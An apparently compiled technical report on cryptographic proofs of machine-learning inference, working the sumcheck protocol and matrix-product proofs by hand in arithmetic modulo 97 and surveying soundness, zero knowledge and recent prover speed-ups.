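# Zero-knowledge and interactive proofs for verifying machine-learning computation: what sumcheck-based schemes can and cannot guarantee

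## What is being proved, and to whom

A proof of machine-learning inference is cryptographic evidence that a particular model, run on a particular input, gave a particular output. The party that ran the model produces the proof, and others can check it without rerunning the model. In many designs, they can also check it without seeing the model's weights, the learned numbers that distinguish it from other models with the same architecture.

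In the usual setting, a client sends a prompt to a language model on someone else's servers and gets back only text. To save money, the provider could have passed the request to a smaller model, or stored the right model's weights at lower precision than advertised (quantization). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds that the server may have cut the answer short or chosen words using different randomness than it promised. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points to variants with extra training, which can make a model less safe as well as less capable. Someone other than the provider may also be responsible. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), when Anthropic announced FlashProve, its prototype for proving inference, in November 2026, it named a routing service that secretly swaps models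 and an attacker who tampers with the stream of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In all these cases the reply may still read well.

It is hard to know how often providers substitute one model for another, because investigators, like users, see only the text that comes back. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which sends crafted questions and estimates which known model would give such answers. On a medical benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. An unstable service can also give bad answers, and the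 paper treats a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof. It does not extend the result to the other 14 services.

*API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a small share of requests to a cheaper model. This would be harder to catch because most replies are unaffected. An auditor must also avoid accusing honest providers, who may deploy the same model with different settings. Quantization is even harder to detect. With eight queries per endpoint, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could perfectly separate two providers that declared different precisions for one model, but for another model the score was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing. Even the perfect score may reflect some other difference between the two providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only detection "fundamentally unreliable".

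### The statement

A cryptographic proof sidesteps the guessing by fixing an exact claim, the statement, and proving that. For inference it reads, in its simplest form:

*There are weights W that match the public commitment C, and the public architecture F, run with W on the input x, gives the output y.*

The architecture specifies the model's layers, their widths and the order in which they run. The commitment is a short string that the provider publishes once and that ties it to one set of weights. In this form F, C, x and y are public. The weights and every intermediate result between input and output are private, and together they are called the witness. The prover holds the witness and argues for the statement, and the verifier checks the argument. In the typical arrangement, the service provider is the prover and the client is the verifier (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey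 of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*).

The verifier can also be someone other than the client. An outside evaluator that has tested a model cannot confirm that the public now gets the same one, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) notes. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose model decides on loans. The bank publishes a commitment to its model, perhaps after an auditor has certified it, and proves each decision. A customer then knows that the decision came from that model and used only the declared data, with no undeclared field for race or gender.

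For a language model, the simple form leaves gaps that let a server cheat without proving anything false. Solberg's system, also called Sable, therefore uses a longer statement that contains the weight commitment, the prompt, the generated tokens, a decoding policy and a nonce. The decoding policy sets the temperature (how random the choice of words is), the maximum length and the tokens that end a reply. The nonce is a random string that the client supplies. It feeds the seed for the sampling, so the server cannot choose the randomness itself. The reply must also end at its first stop token or at the maximum length. Without that rule, every opening stretch of a correct reply would also count as correct, and the server could truncate replies at will. The prompt in the statement has to be the whole sequence that the model read, including any system prompt the server put before the client's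 words.

Two systems that both "prove inference" can establish rather different things. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve by default checks a single token, the one the model ranks highest after a given window of text. It does not check sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a complete, shorter one.

A prover can also make statements about training and testing, which Peng and colleagues distinguish from inference. In verifiable training, the prover shows that new weights came from a declared procedure on committed data. In verifiable testing, it shows that a reported accuracy came from a declared test set. The method in this report is much the same for all three, and inference is the main example.

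### What makes it a proof

Once the statement is fixed, a proof system consists of a procedure for the prover and one for the verifier, who then accepts or rejects the proof. In an interactive proof, the two exchange messages, and the verifier's messages are random challenges that the prover cannot predict. Cryptographers want proof systems to have several properties, but a given system may have only some of them.

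Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement. This rules out schemes that reject correct work because two machines rounded a number differently.

Soundness means that, whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a false statement only with a small probability, called the soundness error. This probability is over the verifier's random choices and requires no assumption about how likely provers are to cheat. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns training, soundness means that a trainer cannot substitute uncommitted weights, alter the declared architecture or claim a score that the committed weights do not reach.

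The strength of the guarantee depends on which dishonest provers the bound covers. A system is a proof in the strict sense if the bound holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, and an argument if it holds only against provers with realistic computing power. Balbás and colleagues define soundness for their interactive proofs against any algorithm, while Solberg claims only that no efficient prover can cheat, except with small probability. The weaker claim is hard to avoid when a system uses a short commitment to the weights. Because the commitment is far shorter than the weights, many different sets of weights must share the same commitment, and a prover with unlimited time could find a second set and switch to it. A realistic prover cannot do this if the commitment scheme is secure. Most systems for neural networks therefore combine a core that is sound against any prover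 with a commitment that is sound only against provers with bounded computing power, which makes the whole system an argument. Such systems are still loosely called proofs, and this report does the same where the difference does not matter.

Short commitments also create a subtler problem. The statement above says that matching weights exist. If many sets of weights match the string C, one of them might happen to turn x into y even though nobody has ever seen it, and the statement would be true but nearly useless. The client wants assurance that the prover has such weights. Knowledge soundness provides this by guaranteeing that any prover that can produce an accepted proof must know a valid witness. The formal definition requires an extractor, an algorithm that could recover the witness from a successful prover by running it, possibly many times with different challenges. The extractor is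 used only in the mathematical argument and is never run against a real provider.

Zero knowledge protects the prover by ensuring that the verifier learns nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers formalize this by requiring a simulator, an algorithm that generates proofs that look just like real ones without access to the witness. The verifier could therefore have worked out alone anything it can work out from a real proof. The output remains public, though, and zero knowledge does not limit what a client can infer about a model from its answers. Sable is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg limits it to models whose weights are already public, where the client still wants to know that the server ran them.

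Balbás and colleagues call an argument succinct if the total communication grows only polylogarithmically with the size of the witness, that is, like a power of its logarithm, so a witness a thousand times larger adds little to the proof. Succinct arguments usually also take little computation to check. If they didn't, a client might as well download the model and run it, where the provider allows that.

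An interactive proof convinces the verifier who chose the challenges. The transcript gives a third party little assurance, since the prover and a cooperating verifier could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. An auditor who wants to file the proof, or a bank that wants every customer to be able to check it, needs a version without live challenges. A hash function can generate the challenges instead, but this requires a further assumption.

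### Arithmetic that leaves no remainder

Neural networks normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its results. Proofs use arithmetic in a field, in the simplest case the integers modulo a prime, where each result is replaced by its remainder after division by the prime. If the prime is 13, then 9 + 8 = 17 becomes 4, and 4 × 10 = 40 becomes 1, because 40 is three times 13 plus 1. Dividing by 4 is therefore the same as multiplying by 10. Every number except 0 has such a partner, so division by any nonzero number is exact and no result needs rounding.

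A field also lets a verifier check a claim with little computation by testing it at a random point. Suppose the correct result of some calculation is the line 3*x* + 5, and a cheating prover claims 7*x* + 2 instead. Modulo 13, the two lines meet only where 4*x* = 3, which gives *x* = 3 × 10 = 30, or 4, where both have the value 4. A verifier who picks *x* at random from the 13 possible values and compares the two results therefore fails to detect the false claim once in 13 times. This soundness error of 1/13 is far too large for use, but a bigger field reduces it. Solberg draws its random points from a field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, an extension of the integers modulo 2,130,706,433, where a false line would pass about once in 2<sup>124</sup> tries. Polynomials of higher degree can meet at more points, at most as many as their degree, so the error grows a little but stays negligible.

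In arithmetic modulo 13, the numbers 100 and 9 are the same, so a prover who should have shown 100 could show 9 instead. A system for neural networks must therefore keep every quantity in the model small enough, or the prime large enough, to prevent this wrap-around.

### Why ordinary proof systems fit neural networks badly

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs and zero knowledge in the 1980s. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a single value. In 2008, Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the protocol now called GKR, which applies sumcheck to a layered computation one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. Neural networks are also layered, and work on proving their computations dates from 2017. A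 survey by Peng and colleagues covers June 2017 to August 2025 and selects 27 representative studies.

By then, general-purpose proof systems could already handle any computation written as an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications in a field. In a common format, the rank-1 constraint system, each multiplication of two private values becomes its own equation, and its result is added to the witness, which the prover must commit to. This is fine for small programs, but a neural network consists mostly of matrix products, in which the number of multiplications far exceeds the amount of data.

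Solberg tests his system on Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 64 layers. One of the several matrix products in each layer multiplies a table with a row for every token and 5,120 columns by a 5,120 by 27,648 weight matrix. For 4,096 tokens, that product takes about 580 billion multiplications, while the two matrices and their result contain about 276 million numbers in total. For 16,384 tokens, it takes 2.3 trillion multiplications. In Solberg's proof for a sequence of that length, the prover commits to about 600 billion values across all 64 layers, so the proof cannot be recording every multiplication. It uses sumcheck to check each matrix product as a whole, and the prover's extra work therefore grows with the size of the matrices.

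Balbás and colleagues say that general-purpose systems based on sumcheck have the best proving times, with work proportional to the size of the circuit. But they argue that encoding a computation as a circuit adds so much overhead that even these systems become impractical on large inputs. The savings come from applying sumcheck directly to the structure of an operation such as a matrix product, without encoding it as a circuit.

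Researchers first did this by hand, for one kind of computation at a time. For example, zkCNN is a proof system for convolutional networks, which have long been used on images, and it has a special protocol for convolutions. Such systems are fast, but Balbás and colleagues find that they are hard to combine and modify. Someone who wants to add a new type of layer, or to prove an image-processing step together with the network that takes the image as input, has to rework the protocol and prove its soundness again. This is a serious drawback because model designs change often, but benchmarks of proving time don't measure it.

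Balbás and colleagues build a separate component for each operation, called a verifiable evaluation scheme, and standardize how these components connect. The verifier handles only fingerprints of the operation's input and output. A fingerprint is a short value computed from the data at a random point, much like the value of the lines above at a random *x*. Each component turns a claim about the output's fingerprint into a claim about the input's fingerprint. Since one layer's input is the previous layer's output, components with compatible fingerprints can be chained. Balbás and colleagues prove once, for all such components, that the chain is sound if each component is, so a new layer type needs only one new component. The components for matrix products, convolutions and GKR-style circuits use the sumcheck protocol to get from the output claim to the input claim.

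## The sumcheck protocol, worked through by hand

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. With weights (2, 1, 3, 4) and inputs (1, 5, 2, 3), the total is 2 + 5 + 6 + 12 = 25. A verifier could check that sum directly, but each neuron in the Qwen2.5-32B matrix product described above has 5,120 inputs, and each layer has thousands of neurons. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up, and a whole matrix product reduces to one such sum of products. The four-input neuron is small enough to work through the protocol by hand, using arithmetic modulo 97.

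### From a table to a polynomial

The protocol works on polynomials, so the lists of numbers have to become polynomials first. Label the four positions in the weight list 00, 01, 10 and 11, and read the list as a function of two binary digits: W(0,0) = 2, W(0,1) = 1, W(1,0) = 3 and W(1,1) = 4. Many polynomials take these four values, but only one of them has degree at most one in each variable. Cryptographers call it the multilinear extension of the list. For the weights it is

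W(X₁, X₂) = 2 + X₁ − X₂ + 2X₁X₂,

and for the inputs it is

V(X₁, X₂) = 1 + X₁ + 4X₂ − 3X₁X₂.

Unlike the list, the polynomial also has values where X₁ and X₂ are not 0 or 1. At any point (r₁, r₂), its value is a weighted mix of the four entries:

W(r₁, r₂) = 2(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) + 1(1 − r₁)r₂ + 3r₁(1 − r₂) + 4r₁r₂.

The factor beside each entry equals 1 at that entry's label and 0 at the other three. At (10, 7) the four factors are 54, −63, −60 and 70, so the value is 108 − 63 − 180 + 280 = 145, or 48 modulo 97. A list of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers gives a polynomial in n variables, and a list of any other length is first padded at the end with zeros to the next power of two. The 5,120 weights of a real neuron, padded to 8,192, give a polynomial in 13 variables.

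The value of this polynomial at a random point can serve as the list's fingerprint. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma extends the earlier comparison of two lines to several variables. As Georgetown University's *Lecture 3* states it, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Suppose someone changes the last weight from 4 to 5. The two extensions then differ by X₁X₂, which is zero at (r₁, r₂) only if r₁ or r₂ is zero. That happens at 193 of the 9,409 possible points, within the lemma's bound of 194 for total degree 2. At (10, 7) the altered list gives 21 instead of 48. The point must stay secret until the list is final, because anyone who knows it earlier can look for a different list with the same value there.

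### The rounds

Let the polynomial g be the product of W and V. The prover's claim about the neuron is now that g(0,0) + g(0,1) + g(1,0) + g(1,1) = 25.

In general, g has n variables and degree at most d in each, and the prover claims that its values over all 2<sup>n</sup> settings of the variables to 0 or 1 add up to some number C. The verifier keeps a running claim, which starts as C. The protocol takes one round per variable, and round i goes as follows:

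1. The prover sends a polynomial s<sub>i</sub>(X) in one variable. It should equal the sum of g with the earlier variables set to the earlier challenges, variable i left open as X, and all later variables summed over 0 and 1.
2. The verifier checks that s<sub>i</sub> has degree at most d and that s<sub>i</sub>(0) + s<sub>i</sub>(1) equals the running claim.
3. The verifier picks a random field element r<sub>i</sub>, sends it to the prover, and takes s<sub>i</sub>(r<sub>i</sub>) as the new running claim.

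After the last round, the verifier computes g at the point (r₁, …, r<sub>n</sub>) and accepts if the value equals the running claim.

For the neuron, the prover starts by leaving X₁ open and summing over X₂. Where X₂ = 0, the weight polynomial is 2 + X and the input polynomial is 1 + X. Where X₂ = 1, they are 1 + 3X and 5 − 2X. The prover therefore sends

s₁(X) = (2 + X)(1 + X) + (1 + 3X)(5 − 2X) = 7 + 16X − 5X².

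Its values at 0 and 1 are 7, the contribution of the first two inputs, and 18, the contribution of the last two. They add up to 25, as they should. The verifier then picks 10 at random. The polynomial's value at 10 is 7 + 160 − 500 = −333, which is 55 modulo 97, so the running claim becomes 55.

With X₁ set to 10, the weight polynomial is 12 + 19X and the input polynomial is 11 − 26X. Their product, reduced modulo 97, is the second message:

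s₂(X) = 35 − 6X − 9X².

Its values at 0 and 1 are 35 and 20, which add up to 55. The verifier picks 7, and the running claim becomes 35 − 42 − 441 = −448, which is 37 modulo 97. The verifier then computes W(10, 7) = 48 and V(10, 7) = 23. Their product is 1,104, which is also 37 modulo 97, so the verifier accepts.

The random challenge keeps the number of claims from growing. After the first message the verifier holds two claims, that the first half of the sum is 7 and that the second half is 18. Worldcoin's *Sumcheck* works through the version without randomness, in which the verifier checks both. The number of claims then doubles in every round, and the verifier ends up evaluating g at all 2<sup>n</sup> points. With the challenge, the verifier checks one value at a random point instead of checking both halves. In *Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems*, Lund, Fortnow and colleagues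 describe this step as their method, which reduces checking a low-degree polynomial at two points to checking it at one new point.

A polynomial of degree 2 has three coefficients, but the prover needs to send only two numbers per round. If it sends the value at 1 (18) and the leading coefficient (−5), the verifier can compute the value at 0 as 25 − 18 = 7. For a neuron with 5,120 inputs, the prover therefore sends 26 numbers over 13 rounds. With these shorter messages, the sum in step 2 always matches the claim, so the verifier can detect a false claim only at the final evaluation.

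### A false claim

Suppose the prover claims that the neuron's output is 26. The honest first polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 25, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, say 7 + 17X − 5X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 19, which add up to 26, so the check passes. The false polynomial differs from the true one by X, so the two agree only at 0. The verifier picks 10 and gets 7 + 170 − 500 = −323, which reduces to 65, while the true value is 55.

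The values of the prover's second message at 0 and 1 must now add up to 65. Those of the honest message add up to 55, which would fail at once, so the prover sends 35 + 4X − 9X², whose values are 35 and 30. At the challenge 7 this gives 35 + 28 − 441 = −378 ≡ 10 (mod 97). The verifier computes 48 × 23 ≡ 37, which is not 10, and rejects.

If the first challenge had been 0, the lie would have worked. Both polynomials equal 7 there, so the running claim would have become true, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. A cleverer prover gets two chances per round by sending a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at two points. For example, 32 + 76X − 17X² agrees with the true polynomial at 2 and 3. It also passes the sum check, since its values at 0 and 1 are 32 and 91, which add up to 123, or 26 modulo 97.

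The prover cannot get three chances, because two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. The degree check in step 2 enforces this limit. Without it, the prover could add 1 − (X − 1)<sup>96</sup> to the honest first message. Modulo 97, that expression is 1 when X = 1 and 0 everywhere else, so the new message would add up to 26 and still agree with the honest one at 96 of the 97 possible challenges. *The Sum-Check Protocol*, a textbook chapter, gives this attack in general form and notes that the verifier must know the degree bound beforehand and not take it from the prover. When the verifier accepts only two or three numbers per round, as above, the prover cannot send a polynomial above the degree bound.

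The verifier's choice of degree bound also matters. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on a computer-verified proof of a version of sumcheck that checks each message's degree against the total degree of the remaining polynomial. For the neuron, that bound is 4 in the first round, which would let through a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at four points. The paper therefore also uses the textbook version, which bounds the degree in each variable separately.

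### How likely a lie is to survive

The same reasoning gives the error bound for any sum. If the original claim is false, the verifier accepts only if the running claim turns true in some round, because the final check compares it with the real value of g. Take the round in which that happens. The running claim was false when the round began, so the prover's polynomial, which adds up to it, differs from the true polynomial. The difference has degree at most d and is zero at no more than d points. The prover sent it before seeing the challenge, so the challenge lands on one of those points with probability at most d divided by the size of the field. Adding this up over n rounds gives

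soundness error ≤ n × d / (size of the field).

For the neuron, the soundness error is at most 2 × 2 / 97 = 4/97, or 4.12%. The bound is nearly exact, since a cheating prover that can succeed on two of the 97 possible challenges in each round has a total success probability of 1 − (95/97)², or 4.08%. No amount of computing power improves those odds, so sumcheck on its own is a proof in the strict sense.

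Thirty rounds are enough for a sum of 2<sup>30</sup> (about a billion) terms. With degree 2 and Solberg's field of about 2<sup>124</sup> elements, the error is 60/2<sup>124</sup>, or about 2<sup>−118</sup>. With challenges from his 31-bit base field, it would be about 1 in 35 million. At those odds, a cheating prover would almost certainly fail in one live attempt, but it would soon succeed if it could retry privately, as it can when a hash function supplies the challenges. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, point out a stronger property that matters in that setting. The error is bounded in each round separately, by d divided by the field size, and not only in total.

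### The prover's work

The verifier's savings would be worth little if the prover had to add up the whole sum again for every message. It can avoid this by keeping one table per polynomial and halving each table after every challenge. The rule pairs each entry in the first half of the table with the matching entry in the second half:

new entry = first + challenge × (second − first).

With the challenge 10, the weights (2, 1, 3, 4) become 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 and 1 + 10 × 3 = 31. The inputs (1, 5, 2, 3) become 11 and −15, which is 82 modulo 97. These two tables contain everything the prover needs for round 2. The challenge 7 reduces the weights to 48 and the inputs to 23, the two values used in the final check.

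Because the tables halve each round, all the later rounds together take no more work than the first. For a product of d polynomials over a table of length M, Dao and colleagues count d²(M − 1) field multiplications in total. The proof for the neuron therefore takes 12 multiplications, compared with 4 to compute the neuron itself. For a long sum of products of two factors, the proof takes about four field multiplications per term.

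Those multiplications are slow, however. On an Apple M4 Max laptop, Dao and colleagues found that multiplying in a field of about 256 bits took 29 times as long as multiplying ordinary 64-bit integers (10.5 nanoseconds against 0.36). The tables also take a lot of memory when a sum has billions of terms. In Jolt, which proves runs of ordinary computer programs, sumchecks take 65 to 70% of the proving time on long runs. Thaler (2025) nevertheless argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that sumcheck is what makes the fastest provers fast, because it reduces how much data the prover must commit to.

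### Recent speed-ups

The numbers in a computation usually start out small. Solberg's weights, for example, are 8-bit integers. The random challenges are large, so the tables fill with large numbers once the prover halves them. Half of the work in a long sum falls in the first round and a quarter in the second, so *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving* (Bagad, Dao and colleagues, 2025) and its 2026 extended version have the prover postpone the halving. The prover computes several rounds at once with the challenges as unknowns, then substitutes their values when they arrive.

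For the neuron, two rounds at once take nine products of small integers. The last row and the last column hold leading coefficients in place of values:

| | X₂ = 0 | X₂ = 1 | coefficient of X₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0 | 2 | 5 | −4 |
| X₁ = 1 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| coefficient of X₁² | 1 | −6 | −6 |

Adding the first two columns gives 7, 18 and −5, which are the two values and the leading coefficient of the first message. When the challenge 10 arrives, the prover treats each column as a polynomial in X₁ and evaluates it at 10. The first column is 2 + 3X + X², which gives 132 and reduces to 35. The other two give 20 and −9. These three numbers determine the second message, 35 − 6X − 9X². In a long sum, the prover adds the grids for all groups of four entries into one grid and multiplies by the challenge only at the end. Combining more rounds makes the grid grow faster than the group it covers,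 so there is a best number of rounds to combine.

Dao and colleagues tested this in Jolt by proving a chain of SHA-256 hashes and timing the first sumcheck of Spartan, a proof system that Jolt uses as a component. When memory was plentiful, combining rounds made this step 4.1 to 6.0 times as fast as a version that already had their other improvements. The fastest variant replaces several opening rounds with a single round of higher degree, which slightly increases the verifier's work. On 2,048 hashes it cut the time from 5.9 to 0.55 seconds, a factor of 10.9.

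On 8,192 hashes the improved prover was 57.9 times faster (2.1 seconds against 121), but the unimproved prover needed 50 GB on a laptop with 64 GB and slowed sharply as memory ran short, so the smaller speedup is the better measure of the method itself. A version that recomputes values instead of storing them took 5.6 seconds on the largest test and added 18 MB of memory, compared with 8.6 GB for the fastest variant.

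The speedup is smaller in the most direct measurement for sums like a neuron's, which have two factors per term. Dao and colleagues also postpone the division by the prime, adding up many unreduced products and taking the remainder once. On a sum of 2<sup>26</sup> (about 67 million) terms, this reduced the time on one processor core from 5.3 to 3.8 seconds.

Other sums multiply many factors. Jolt's lookup step, which checks that values appear in a fixed table, can involve 32 of them. The plain method multiplies all the factors at every point the prover needs. Dao and colleagues split the factors into halves, multiply each half at the few points that determine its product, extend the two results to the remaining points with operations that take little compute, and combine them. For four factors this takes 11 large multiplications instead of 15, and for 32 factors 191 instead of 1,023. Jolt's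 lookup step ran 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast with this method. At the highest degree tested, the step's share of the proving time fell from 39.7% to 22.8%, which implies the whole proof took about a fifth less time. The method doesn't help with a neuron's sum, which has only two factors.

Some sums have an extra factor so that the verifier can check many equations at once. In a zerocheck, the prover shows that every number in a list is zero. The verifier picks a random point, and the prover shows that the list's multilinear extension is zero there, using a sumcheck that multiplies each entry by the weighting factor from the formula above. A plain sum of the list would not be enough, since 3 and −3 cancel. This factor is a product of one-variable pieces, and Dao and Thaler's *More Optimizations to Sum-Check Proving* uses that to save roughly 2<sup>n+1</sup> multiplications over large prime fields.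 In the Jolt tests, the 2026 version of this idea made the step 1.26 to 1.47 times as fast.

Dao, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *The Sum-Check Protocol over the Monomial Basis, and Other Optimizations*, store each polynomial's coefficients instead of its values. The weight table becomes (2, −1, 1, 2), and halving it at the challenge 10 gives 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 and −1 + 10 × 2 = 19, with no subtraction. They report a sumcheck prover about 10% faster overall. They also draw challenges from a convenient subset of about 2<sup>128</sup> elements of a 256-bit field, which makes the halving step 1.82 times as fast. The subset is large enough for the error bound, which depends on the number of possible challenges.

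These gains will not fully carry over to neural networks. The Jolt measurements come from a 256-bit field, where a large multiplication takes about 36 machine multiplications by the formula Dao, DeStefano and colleagues use. For a field like Solberg's, built from four 31-bit pieces, a similar formula gives about 9, so there is less to save. Solberg's prover runs only the first round of each sumcheck on small numbers. He notes that the more aggressive methods would apply to his constraints only with coefficients from the large field.

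### What the protocol leaves undone

The last check needs W(10, 7) = 48 and V(10, 7) = 23, which sumcheck doesn't provide. A verifier that knows the data can compute them with little work. ZKProof, which works on standards for zero-knowledge proofs, published an example in which the prover counts the triangles in a network of 1,024 nodes. The sum has about a billion terms, and the protocol takes 30 rounds. The verifier finishes by evaluating the extension of the connection table at three points, which takes three passes over a million entries.

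With a neural network, the client may know the inputs to the first layer but does not have the weights. If the prover states the missing weight value without proof, the protocol guarantees nothing. In the dishonest run above, the running claim ended at 10. The prover could pass by giving the weight value as 89 instead of 48, because 89 × 23 is 10 modulo 97. The verifier therefore needs a separate proof that the stated value was computed from the publicly committed weights. *zkLLMPoT* treats such values as leftover claims of the form "this table's extension has value y at point v", and each sumcheck on private data ends with at least one such claim.

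The messages also reveal the data. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that they contain partial sums that the verifier could not in general have computed alone, so the plain protocol is not zero-knowledge. In the neuron example, a client who knows the inputs learns from the first message that w₁ + 5w₂ = 7, that 2w₃ + 3w₄ = 18, and that −w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ − 2w₄ = −5. The value 35 in the second message is 11 times the halved weight entry, which gives −9w₁ + 10w₃ = 12. The only solution to these four equations modulo 97 is (2, 1, 3, 4), so the client learns all four weights. For a neuron with 5,120 weights, each run yields up to 27 such equations, so about 190 runs on different known inputs could be enough to recover every weight.

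## Proving matrix products and convolutions

A layer of neurons computes thousands of sums of products for every token. Together these sums form a matrix product with one row per token and one column per neuron. In the Qwen2.5-32B product described earlier, each entry takes 5,120 multiplications, while later steps such as rounding or an activation function handle that entry once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes matrix multiplication as the operation that dominates both inference and training. Convolutions likewise take up most of the arithmetic in image networks.

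That one product has about 113 million entries, so running a separate sumcheck for each is impractical. The prover can cover all of them with a single sumcheck, using an idea that predates the sumcheck protocol.

### Multiplying by a random vector

Take the matrices

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]],

where the prover claims that C = AB. Recomputing the product takes 8 multiplications here and n³ for n × n matrices by the schoolbook method. In 1979, Freivalds published a cheaper check. The verifier picks a random vector x and compares Cx with A(Bx). It multiplies B by x first, so it only ever multiplies a matrix by a vector.

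With x = (3, 5), Bx is (45, 61) and A(Bx) is (167, 379), or (70, 88) modulo 97. Cx gives the same result. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, Cx would have been (70, 93). A wrong C differs from AB in at least one row, and for a random x the difference in that row cancels with probability 1/97. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the product, and the prover does no extra work.

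But Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices. In a neural network, the weights are often secret, and the other two matrices are usually intermediate results that the client never sees. Sending them would also require a lot of communication. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives the example of raising an n × n matrix to a high power by squaring it k times. With Freivalds' check, the prover has to send the result of every squaring, or kn² numbers in total.

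### One sumcheck for the whole product

Thaler's protocol uses fingerprints in place of the matrices. An entry of a matrix has a row label and a column label, so the multilinear extension takes a row point and a column point. The protocol rests on one identity:

C̃(r, s) = Σ<sub>y</sub> Ã(r, y) × B̃(y, s).

The tilde marks the extension, and y runs over the inner index, which numbers the columns of A and the rows of B. When r and s label an actual row and column, the identity is the definition of a matrix product. Both sides have degree at most one in each variable of r and s, and only one such polynomial agrees with the table C, so the two sides are equal at every point, including random ones.

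For the 2 × 2 example, suppose the verifier picks row point 3 and column point 5. The extension of C there is

8 × 19 − 10 × 22 − 12 × 43 + 15 × 50 = 166,

which is 69 modulo 97. The prover now has to show that the sum on the right also equals 69. Setting the row variable to 3 mixes the two rows of A with factors −2 and 3, which gives (7, 8). Setting the column variable to 5 mixes the two columns of B with factors −4 and 5, which gives (10, 12). The sum is 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166, or 69.

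This works like Freivalds' check with a random vector on each side of the product. The two vectors shrink the whole matrix claim to a claim about one neuron with inputs (7, 8) and weights (10, 12), and the sumcheck protocol already handles that. There is one round, because the inner index has one binary digit. The prover sends

(7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X²,

whose values at 0 and 1 are 70 and 96, and these add up to 166. The verifier picks the challenge 4, where the polynomial is 198, or 4 modulo 97. The prover then states the two remaining values, 11 for A and 18 for B, and the verifier confirms that 11 × 18 = 198.

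If the prover changes the entry 50 to 51, the extension of C at (3, 5) rises by 15 to 84, but the true sum is still 69, so the prover must defend a false claim in the sumcheck. The verifier accepts the wrong product only if the random point fails to expose the wrong entry or the sumcheck fails to catch the false sum. For n × n matrices, each failure has probability at most 2 log₂ n divided by the size of the field, so the total error probability is at most 4/97 here. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices over Solberg's field, the bound is about 48/2<sup>124</sup>, or less than 2<sup>−118</sup>.

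The verifier ends with two evaluation claims, that the extension of A is 11 at (3, 4) and that the extension of B is 18 at (4, 5), and has not needed either matrix to get there. If A holds the activations from an earlier layer and B the weights, the claim about A becomes the starting claim for that earlier layer, and the verifier checks the claim about B against a commitment. In Thaler's squaring example, the prover sends only the final matrix and a few numbers for each squaring. Thaler also applies the protocol to the diameter of a network, the largest number of steps between any two nodes. For a million nodes, the prover sends kilobytes, whereas one intermediate matrix would have 10<sup>12</sup> entries.

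### Counting the work

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices A and B by the schoolbook method takes 2<sup>36</sup> multiplications, about 69 billion. To prove the result, the prover mixes the rows of A and the columns of B, which takes 2<sup>24</sup> multiplications per matrix, and then runs a sumcheck over 4,096 terms, which adds about 16,000. The total is about 34 million, or one for every 2,048 in the product. The prover sends three field elements in each of 12 rounds and then two final values, a total of 38 elements, or about 600 bytes in Solberg's field.

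Thaler's implementation shows the same pattern on a small scale. Multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices took 18.23 seconds with ordinary 64-bit integers and 73.65 seconds in a field of 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 elements. After computing the product, the prover took another 0.13 seconds to compute its messages. The verifier took 2.89 seconds because in this experiment it read all three matrices and computed their fingerprints itself.

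A system that encodes every multiplication as a constraint would have to commit to all 2<sup>36</sup> results. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that takes 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU to commit to 2<sup>28</sup> values and prove one opening. If that time grew linearly with the number of values, a single matrix product with 2<sup>36</sup> values would take about 33 hours.

Applying GKR to a circuit for the product avoids most of those commitments, but the prover must still process every gate. Thaler's improved version of that method was less than 10 times slower than a program that evaluates the circuit directly, which was a large advance in 2013. Memory is a bigger problem. At 8 bytes per value, 2<sup>36</sup> gates take about 550 GB, compared with 0.4 GB for the three matrices. Thaler expected that as provers got faster, they would run out of memory long before they ran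 out of time.

The matrix protocol has no gates and its proof depends only on the result, so the prover can compute the product with any algorithm, including ones faster than the schoolbook method, and on any hardware that gives the exact answer.

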